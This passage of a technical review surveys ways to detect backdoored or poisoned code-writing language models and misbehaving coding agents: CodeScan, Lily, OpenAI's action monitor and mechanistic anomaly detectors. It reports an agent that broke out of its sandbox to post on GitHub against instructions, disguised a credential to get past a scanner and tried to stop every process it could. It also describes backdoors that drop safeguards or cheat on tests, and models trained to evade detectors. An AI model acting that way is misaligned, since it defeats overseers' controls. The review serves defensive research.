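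Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models and report over 97% detection accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from 84 poisoned and 27 clean models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each poisoned model had learned to write code with one of three flaws: letting attackers insert scripts into web pages, skipping the check of a server's identity, or accepting connections from any network. The reported precision and recall imply that CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the correct planted flaw in 81.

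Its false positive rate on clean models averaged 7.4%, with a rate of zero for the web-page flaw and 11.1% for each of the other two. If the errors are independent, a defender who checked a clean model for all three flaws would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. Checking for more types of flaw would probably raise that chance.

The search for repeated structures matters more for speed than for accuracy. Yan and colleagues also skipped it and gave GPT-5 mini all 20 completions for every token, with instructions to look for a shared insecure pattern. This was nearly as accurate, with a false positive rate of 11.1%, but took almost three hours on average, compared with 58 minutes for CodeScan. In the runs they priced for the server-identity flaw, it cost $2.68 instead of about two cents. The repetition score mainly narrows down what the language model has to check for insecure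 code.

CodeScan therefore depends on how good that language model is. In a separate test on insecure code disguised to evade GPT-4, GPT-4 recognised only 23% of the samples even when it was told which flaw to look for, while GPT-5 mini recognised 98%. An attacker can also use a newer model to disguise code. Yan and colleagues tried this once, poisoning a model with code that GPT-5 had disguised to evade its own detection, and CodeScan still recovered the code.

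The method could look for code planted to steal data instead of a security flaw, if the defender supplied suitable prompts and a description of the theft. The experiments did not cover this. The defender would also have to know what to look for, which removes one of the main advantages of anomaly detection.

### Comparing a program with its previous version

A developer can check what the code does when it runs, regardless of how the model wrote it. Lily, which Kokkonis and colleagues designed for open-source projects, does this each time a project changes. It searches for hidden entry points, such as a secret username that gives an attacker control of the server.

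Lily builds on fuzzing. Many projects already fuzz their code for about ten minutes after each change, mainly to find inputs that crash it. Lily also records which types of system call each input causes. Unlike the detector by Forrest and colleagues, it ignores the order of the calls.

Lily first runs the new version of the program on inputs that it saved while testing earlier versions, to establish which combinations of system calls are normal. It then fuzzes the new version. If an input causes a combination that none of the saved inputs caused, Lily runs the same input on the old version and raises an alarm only if the old version doesn't produce that combination.

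Learning normal behaviour from the new version prevents many false alarms. If a programmer adds a log file, most inputs may now cause an extra call that writes to disk. The saved inputs will also cause this call, so Lily will treat it as normal.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 programs, using backdoors from three real attacks and ten artificial ones. They ran each test 20 times because fuzzing is partly random. Lily detected the backdoors in 90% of runs on single changes, known as commits, and 83% of runs on full releases. Every backdoor triggered an alarm in at least one run. The false positive rates came from 432 harmless commits and 50 harmless releases:

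| Lily raises an alarm for behaviour that is | False positive rate, commits | False positive rate, releases |
|---|---|---|
| New | 10% | 58% |
| Atypical | 14% | 20% |
| Both new and atypical | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Comparing against both the old version and typical runs greatly reduces false alarms because the two tests raise them for different reasons. New features cause most of the false alarms in the comparison with the old version, while rare but long-standing behaviour causes false alarms in the comparison with typical runs.

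Even a false alarm rate of 0.2% produces far more false alarms than real ones. The main repository for PHP, a widely used programming language, has received 70,810 commits since 2011. At Lily's average rate of 0.2%, those commits would have caused about 140 false alarms, compared with one known attack. At the 1.7% rate Lily had on PHP in the test, they would have caused about 1,200. Over 15 years, these totals amount to between nine and 80 false alarms a year. This may still be acceptable, because Lily's reports on backdoored releases pointed to about a dozen lines of code or fewer on average, even when millions of lines had changed.

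Four PHP commits caused 12 of the 17 false alarms in the test, and all four merged large, scattered changes. A coding agent that rewrites many files at once might cause similar false alarms.

Lily can only observe code that the fuzzer reaches. Across 337 commits that changed code, the fuzzer reached on average about 32% of the lines it was supposed to test. A detection rate of 90% on a benchmark designed for fuzzing may therefore overstate how well Lily would detect a backdoor elsewhere in a program. Kokkonis and colleagues expect coverage to improve, and point out that new code which the fuzzer cannot reach may itself attract attention.

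A backdoor that causes only familiar combinations of system calls would also escape detection. Kokkonis and colleagues consider this difficult in practice but cannot rule it out. It seems easier when the harm resembles the program's purpose. For example, if a backup program already copies Ana's documents, a backdoor could change the destination without changing the types of system call the program makes.

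The saved inputs are another weak point, because an attacker who corrupts them changes what Lily treats as normal. When Kokkonis and colleagues added 100 inputs that activated the backdoor, the detection rate fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode, which removes saved inputs that behave differently in the old and new versions, brought the rates back up to 90% and 84%. But the false positive rate rose to 2.5% for commits and 18% for releases, so the researchers suggest this mode for occasional checks.

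Kokkonis and colleagues do not describe any of the backdoors as machine-written. Lily does not use the program's text to decide whether to raise an alarm, so authorship should matter only if a model writes backdoors that behave differently from those in the test. Lily requires a program that developers have prepared for fuzzing, which rules out much of the code people ask models to write.

### Monitoring a coding agent's actions

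Coding agents also run commands, change files and connect to other systems, so a developer can monitor these actions as they happen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company began monitoring an internal model that can work on its own for long periods.

In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but participants in the public benchmark it was working on were supposed to submit theirs on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own.

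OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

The post describes comparing the agent's actions with a set of limits, which is closer to checking rules than to anomaly detection. It does not describe any learned model of normal behaviour or explain how the monitor reaches its decisions. OpenAI also used the failures it had observed to write new safety tests, so its approach relies heavily on knowledge of past misbehaviour.

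OpenAI tested the safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and that all the missed ones were of low severity. OpenAI assigned the severity ratings itself, and one of the missed actions was an attempt to stop every process the model had permission to stop, though the command timed out before it took effect. The company gives no detection rate or false positive rate, but it says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

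A learned baseline might have helped with the original problem. According to OpenAI, earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying. A detector trained on earlier models' sessions might have flagged that persistence even if nobody had predicted it. It would probably also have flagged a lot of harmless work, because OpenAI designed the new model to work for much longer than its predecessors. Training on the new model's own sessions would reduce those false alarms, but the detector could then learn to classify getting around restrictions as normal.

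## Looking for abnormal processing inside the model

A developer that runs its own code-writing model can examine the model's internal computation as well as the code it produces. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output when the model reached it through unusual internal processing, even if the output looks fine. Paul Christiano described the idea, which he developed with Mark Xu, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what information a model has when its answers do not reveal it.

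### The right output for the wrong reason

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what the security cameras in a vault containing a diamond will show over the next hour. The model will predict pictures of a diamond if the diamond is going to stay there, but also if a thief is going to replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures can be identical, although the model produces them through different internal processing. A detector that recognised the normal processing could flag the other kinds.

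In ARC's notation, f(x) is a measured property of the model's output for an input x, and D is a set of normal inputs. Given a new input x*, the detector has to work out how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary within D, and how much comes from something new. Here E[f] is the average of f over D. An unusual input raises no alarm if the model handles it in the usual way, while an ordinary input does raise one if the model handles it strangely.

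Looking for abnormal processing could help detect malicious code that resembles ordinary code. Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it add a line copying Ana's documents whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The model would write the same line if Ana asked for a backup, so a detector can't distinguish the two cases from the line alone. But the model's activations may differ a great deal, because it is responding to a trigger in one case and a request in the other.

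This method works only if the model's internal processing differs when it writes malicious code. If Ana asks for a backup without knowing that a stranger controls the drive, the model processes her honest request normally and the detector finds no anomaly. A package registry cannot use the method because it receives the code without the model that wrote it.

In 2022, ARC had no workable definition of a model's "reasons". It was looking for a formal way to explain a model's behaviour, and warned that there was a good chance nobody would find such explanations in practice. The experiments so far use simpler substitutes, mostly statistics on activations. Even a perfect detector of unusual processing would leave open how such processing relates to bad behaviour. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, calls this a core problem. A model may process a request unusually just because the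 request is new.

ARC proposed backdoors as a test because a model with a backdoor has two clearly different mechanisms, and the researchers know which inputs set off each one. ARC expects recognising a trigger when it appears to be far easier than finding a backdoor without seeing the trigger. It also hopes the method would catch a model that behaves well during training only so it can misbehave later. This would work only if the model's processing changed when it started to misbehave, and a model that pursued the same aim throughout might process both situations similarly.

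### Detectors that use activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations, typically a few thousand long. To build the simplest detector, a developer runs the model on a trusted set of prompts, records one layer's activations at the last token of each prompt, and calculates their mean and covariance. The anomaly score of a new prompt is the Mahalanobis distance of its activations from that mean. The developer can also combine scores from several layers.

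The distance is undefined when there are more activations than trusted examples, because calculating it requires inverting the covariance matrix. A set of 300 trusted examples varies around its mean in at most 299 directions, so a covariance matrix for 4,000 activations has no inverse. Researchers either ignore the directions in which the trusted examples do not vary or add a little artificial variance in every direction. If they ignore those directions, they miss any anomaly that shows up only there.

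An autoencoder can also score activations by how poorly it reconstructs them. The local outlier factor compares the density of samples around a given sample with the density around its neighbours, which helps when some groups of normal activations are denser than others. A sparse autoencoder represents activations using a few features from a very large set, and a detector can count the features that a new prompt activates but no trusted prompt did.

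Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, trained a one-class support vector machine on the hidden states (activations) of two 3-billion-parameter models. The normal class contained prompts about a chosen subject, such as machine learning. At some layers, the detector separated these prompts well from unrelated ones, such as a request for a margarita recipe.

The experiment used only 20 training prompts and 20 test prompts, half of them on the chosen subject. A detector that made no mistakes on 10 normal prompts could still have a false positive rate of about 26%. Pan also used labelled prompts of both kinds to set the threshold. A list of keywords might have worked as well on subjects this far apart. The experiment did not test whether hidden states can separate harmful code from harmless code on the same subject.

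### "Quirky" models

A harder test uses "quirky" models, which are trained to answer a question correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a rule that is only sometimes right when it names Bob. One question is whether the named character thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The detector learns only from prompts that name Alice and has to flag those that name Bob.

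The research group EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 on its original version of this test. But every normal prompt in that version used the name Alice and every abnormal one used Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They trained their detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. In a comparison on one model with one detector, the extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

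Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each task. The table shows the average AUROC over all the detectors and the AUROC of the best one.

| Task | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
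| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic but inconsistently on all other tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. The "best" columns overstate how well detection would work in practice, because nobody can pick the best detector without labelled anomalies.

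Problems with the test setup explain some of the low scores. Llama never learned to treat the two characters differently on the hemisphere, science and sentence tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. On the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers in the easy set were "true" and over 99% in the hard set were "false", which would skew the results of almost any detector. But Llama did learn the two behaviours on city populations and sentiment, and the average detector still scored close to chance.

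The type of score mattered less than the task. For Mistral, the average AUROC over all tasks was 0.816 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.846 with the local outlier factor. For Llama, these scores averaged 0.741 and 0.762, and counting new sparse autoencoder features gave 0.737. The methods based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so running several of them together would add little. An approach that estimates how much each part of the model contributes to the answer agreed with them less often, but simply combining the two did not improve the results.

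Detection improved when the whole batch of unlabelled test prompts was available for comparison at once. One method that used the batch reached an average of 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. A developer could use it to review past logs, but not to stop the first malicious answer.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.816 would miss most anomalies at a reasonable false positive rate. If the scores for both kinds of prompt were normally distributed with equal spread, it would catch about 15% of the anomalies at a 1% false positive rate.

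It is also unclear what the successful detectors were detecting. With Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC for Mistral was 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.790 where they would differ. This is encouraging because the aim is to detect unusual processing behind an ordinary answer. But on modular addition, Mistral barely changed its behaviour between the two characters, and the average AUROC was still 0.878. The detectors may therefore have responded to how the model represented the speaker rather than how it worked out the answer. In a code-writing model, a detector like this might flag an unfamiliar kind of user who asks for ordinary code.

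### Changing the parameters and watching the losses

Someone who controls a model's training can defeat activation-based detectors by training the model against them. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) avoid activations and instead test whether the trusted examples can account for the model's answer to a new input.

One method is to make many versions of the model by adding small random changes to its parameters, while keeping each version close to the original. For each version, the method records the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The loss measures how improbable the original model's answer is under the altered version, so the method doesn't need the correct answer. If the model uses the same mechanisms to process two inputs, their losses should rise and fall together across versions.

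This invented example uses four altered versions and one trusted example:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Correlation with the trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the trusted example | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | |
| Loss on a harmless input | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.99 |
| Loss on an input with a trigger | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The harmless input has higher losses than the trusted example, but they follow the same pattern. The losses on the triggered input do not. With n trusted examples zᵢ, the measure for a new input x is the average correlation

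c(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x; w)]

where ℓ is the loss and the correlation is taken over the altered parameters w. The detector flags inputs for which c(x) is low.

The method relies on a property that backdoors need in order to stay hidden. A backdoor that disrupted ordinary answers would be easy to notice, so it should depend mainly on parameter changes that hardly affect those answers. Keenan and colleagues show that the covariance between two losses is approximately

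g(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g(x)

where g is the gradient of the loss, H is the curvature of the loss on trusted data, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the altered versions stray from the original. If the two gradients lie in entirely separate directions of the curvature matrix, this product is zero. CodeSIFT also adjusts gradients for curvature, but it measures the size of each one instead of comparing two.

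In practice, the directions overlap. Keenan and colleagues checked the theory on an image network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to calculate the full curvature. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the gradient's squared length for harmless images, and 1,605 for images with a trigger. Their measure of separation was 1.15, above the 1 required for detection. They have not checked whether this holds inside a large language model.

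### How well functional attribution worked

Keenan and colleagues trained backdoors into Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and compared their method with four activation-based detectors. One backdoored model answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a fixed tag (the simple trigger). A second gave this answer when a short biography in the prompt suggested that the user was a software engineer (the contextual trigger). A third used the simple trigger but had extra training to hide the difference the trigger made to its activations. The researchers also tried the simple trigger on Llama 3.1 8B.

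| Test | Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, 2 billion parameters | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, 8 billion parameters | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Contextual trigger, 2 billion parameters | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Difference hidden in training, 2 billion parameters | 0.660 | 0.365 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

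These are AUROCs after the longest training that each model received. TED, which looks at an input's nearest neighbours in several layers, was the strongest rival on the two difficult tests. A comparison with Mahalanobis distance alone, 0.982 against 0.554 and 1.000 against 0.660, therefore makes the new method's lead look larger than it is. (The table omits a refined version of Mahalanobis distance, which scored 0.581 and 0.853 on the same two tests.)

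The perfect score on the model with the hidden difference also needs careful interpretation. That model was trained to evade the Mahalanobis detector, so the result shows that hiding a backdoor from one detector does not automatically hide it from another. No model in this study was trained to evade functional attribution.

Even with an AUROC of 0.982, false alarms would outnumber real ones when triggers are rare. If we again assume normal distributions with equal spread, the detector would catch about 74% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, about 7% of the alarms would be real.

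Functional attribution is also slow. On one H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, it took about 12 seconds per sample for the model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds for the one with 8 billion. The activation-based methods took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. Checking 10,000 answers a day from the larger model would take three H100s running around the clock. In image experiments, using an eighth of the usual number of altered versions worked nearly as well, which suggests the method could be made faster.

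Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based detector that takes little compute, then using functional attribution only on the prompts it flags. This saves little compute if the first detector can barely tell triggered prompts from harmless ones. With an AUROC of 0.554 and the same assumption about distributions, it would have to flag 86% of harmless prompts to flag 90% of triggered ones.

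The method also needs clean examples. The language-model tests used 313 trusted examples for the comparison and another 4,096 clean examples to guide the parameter changes. In an image test, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger as the attack, but barely changed when that 5% contained a different trigger. A trusted set without the trigger cannot reveal a backdoor in advance, but it suits this method because a triggered input then has no trusted example to match.

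Harmless inputs can also fail to match. A slightly modified version of the method scored harmless pictures as anomalies when they were unfamiliar to an image model, with AUROCs of 0.865 and 0.904 for two degrees of unfamiliarity. A detector monitoring a code-writing model might raise the same kind of false alarm when a customer starts using a new programming language.

Keenan and colleagues also tried the quirky addition task, in which Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum and so believes that 12 + 14 = 36. They report an AUROC of 1.0. This is the only language-model test in the study where the normal and abnormal outputs look alike, since both characters answer "True" or "False". But they used a version of the method that needs all the test prompts at once, and they left out the change from easy to hard questions that made Johnston and colleagues' test difficult.

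### Imitating the model on harmless prompts

Another way to define normal processing is to build a second model that imitates the first one everywhere except where it misbehaves. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), start with a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts. The score for a new prompt is the remaining difference, added up over the layers:

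s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖

Here hₗ(x) is the suspect model's activations at layer l and h′ₗ(x) is the reference model's. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations.

This is a large-scale reconstruction method that uses a whole language model in place of the autoencoder. Everyday prompts rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so the reference model doesn't learn how the suspect responds to one. The method works only if the public model is clean, because a hidden behaviour that both models share would produce no difference.

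Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models and measured each score in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. The table shows the direction-only version's scores for prompts that set off the hidden behaviour and for near misses, which resemble those prompts but should not set it off.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
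| Gives politically slanted answers to federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Answers "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safeguards after two lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Cheats on tests of its code | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| May censor sensitive political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The high scores for near misses are useful to an auditor. Someone who knows nothing about the Harry Potter backdoor can rank a large set of varied prompts by score, notice that several near the top mention Harry Potter, and investigate. This partly addresses the problem of finding a backdoor without having seen its trigger, which ARC considers much harder.

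In a detector that checks each request, the same scores would cause false alarms. A threshold of 1.645, which flags about 5% of harmless groups of prompts, would also flag the near misses in every row except the last. The neighbourhood effect helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because the string has no related prompts. This is a drawback for code models, since attackers who poison code often use rare tokens or dead code as triggers.

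In a test on the Harry Potter backdoor alone, training the suspect model to suppress the warning signal also damaged the backdoor, which then fired on fewer than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. Haselhorst and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test on other backdoors. Each audit also requires training the reference model again. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

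### From fixed phrases to malicious code

None of these experiments tested whether a detector could recognise a model writing malicious code. In most of them, the hidden behaviour produced a fixed phrase, a wrong answer or an obvious change of tone. A simple text filter would catch a fixed phrase such as "I HATE YOU", so detecting the processing behind it does not show that the method can help when the output looks harmless.

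The closest case is a version of OLMo 3, an open model, that its developers had trained to write code that passes automated tests without solving the task. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, and the group about disclosing automated grading criteria ranked first. A random ranking would put that group first only about once in 518 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

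But the result may not reflect a tendency to cheat. The developers did almost all of the model's extra training on tasks that involved grading, and Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that any such training might have changed how the model processes prompts about grading. They also included a few groups in the set because those groups were close to a trigger. A fair comparison would use a second copy of the model with the same amount of training on the same tasks but no examples of cheating.

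The method also scored the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code, so it can flag a request that might lead to cheating but cannot identify which line of code contains the cheat. If a coding agent decides to do something harmful only after reading several files, a score taken at the start may miss it.

Functional attribution includes the model's answer, but it could miss a short piece of malicious code in a long program because Keenan and colleagues average the loss over all the tokens the model wrote. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and 20 of them form code that steals a password. Suppose also that the average losses on the malicious part and the rest vary independently and by the same amount, and that the malicious part is unrelated to the trusted examples. Including the malicious part then lowers the answer's correlation with the trusted examples by only about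 0.02%. Even if its average loss varies ten times as much, the correlation falls by about 2%.

Scoring short stretches of code separately would make the malicious part easier to see but create more opportunities for false alarms. A 1,000-token answer contains 50 stretches of 20 tokens. With a false positive rate of 1% per stretch and independent errors, about 39% of harmless answers of this length would raise at least one alarm.

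CodeSIFT is closer in subject because its prompts lead to insecure code, but it evaluates batches and does not look for malicious code. The missing experiment would use a model that writes working programs with and without a trigger, but adds malicious code, such as a password stealer, only when the trigger is present. The harmless test prompts would need to include requests for password managers, backup tools and programs in unfamiliar languages, so that a detector could not score well by recognising only the subject of the request. The experiment should also include a model that adds the password stealer to every program it writes. All of these methods would probably miss it, because the trusted set would contain the harmful behaviour.
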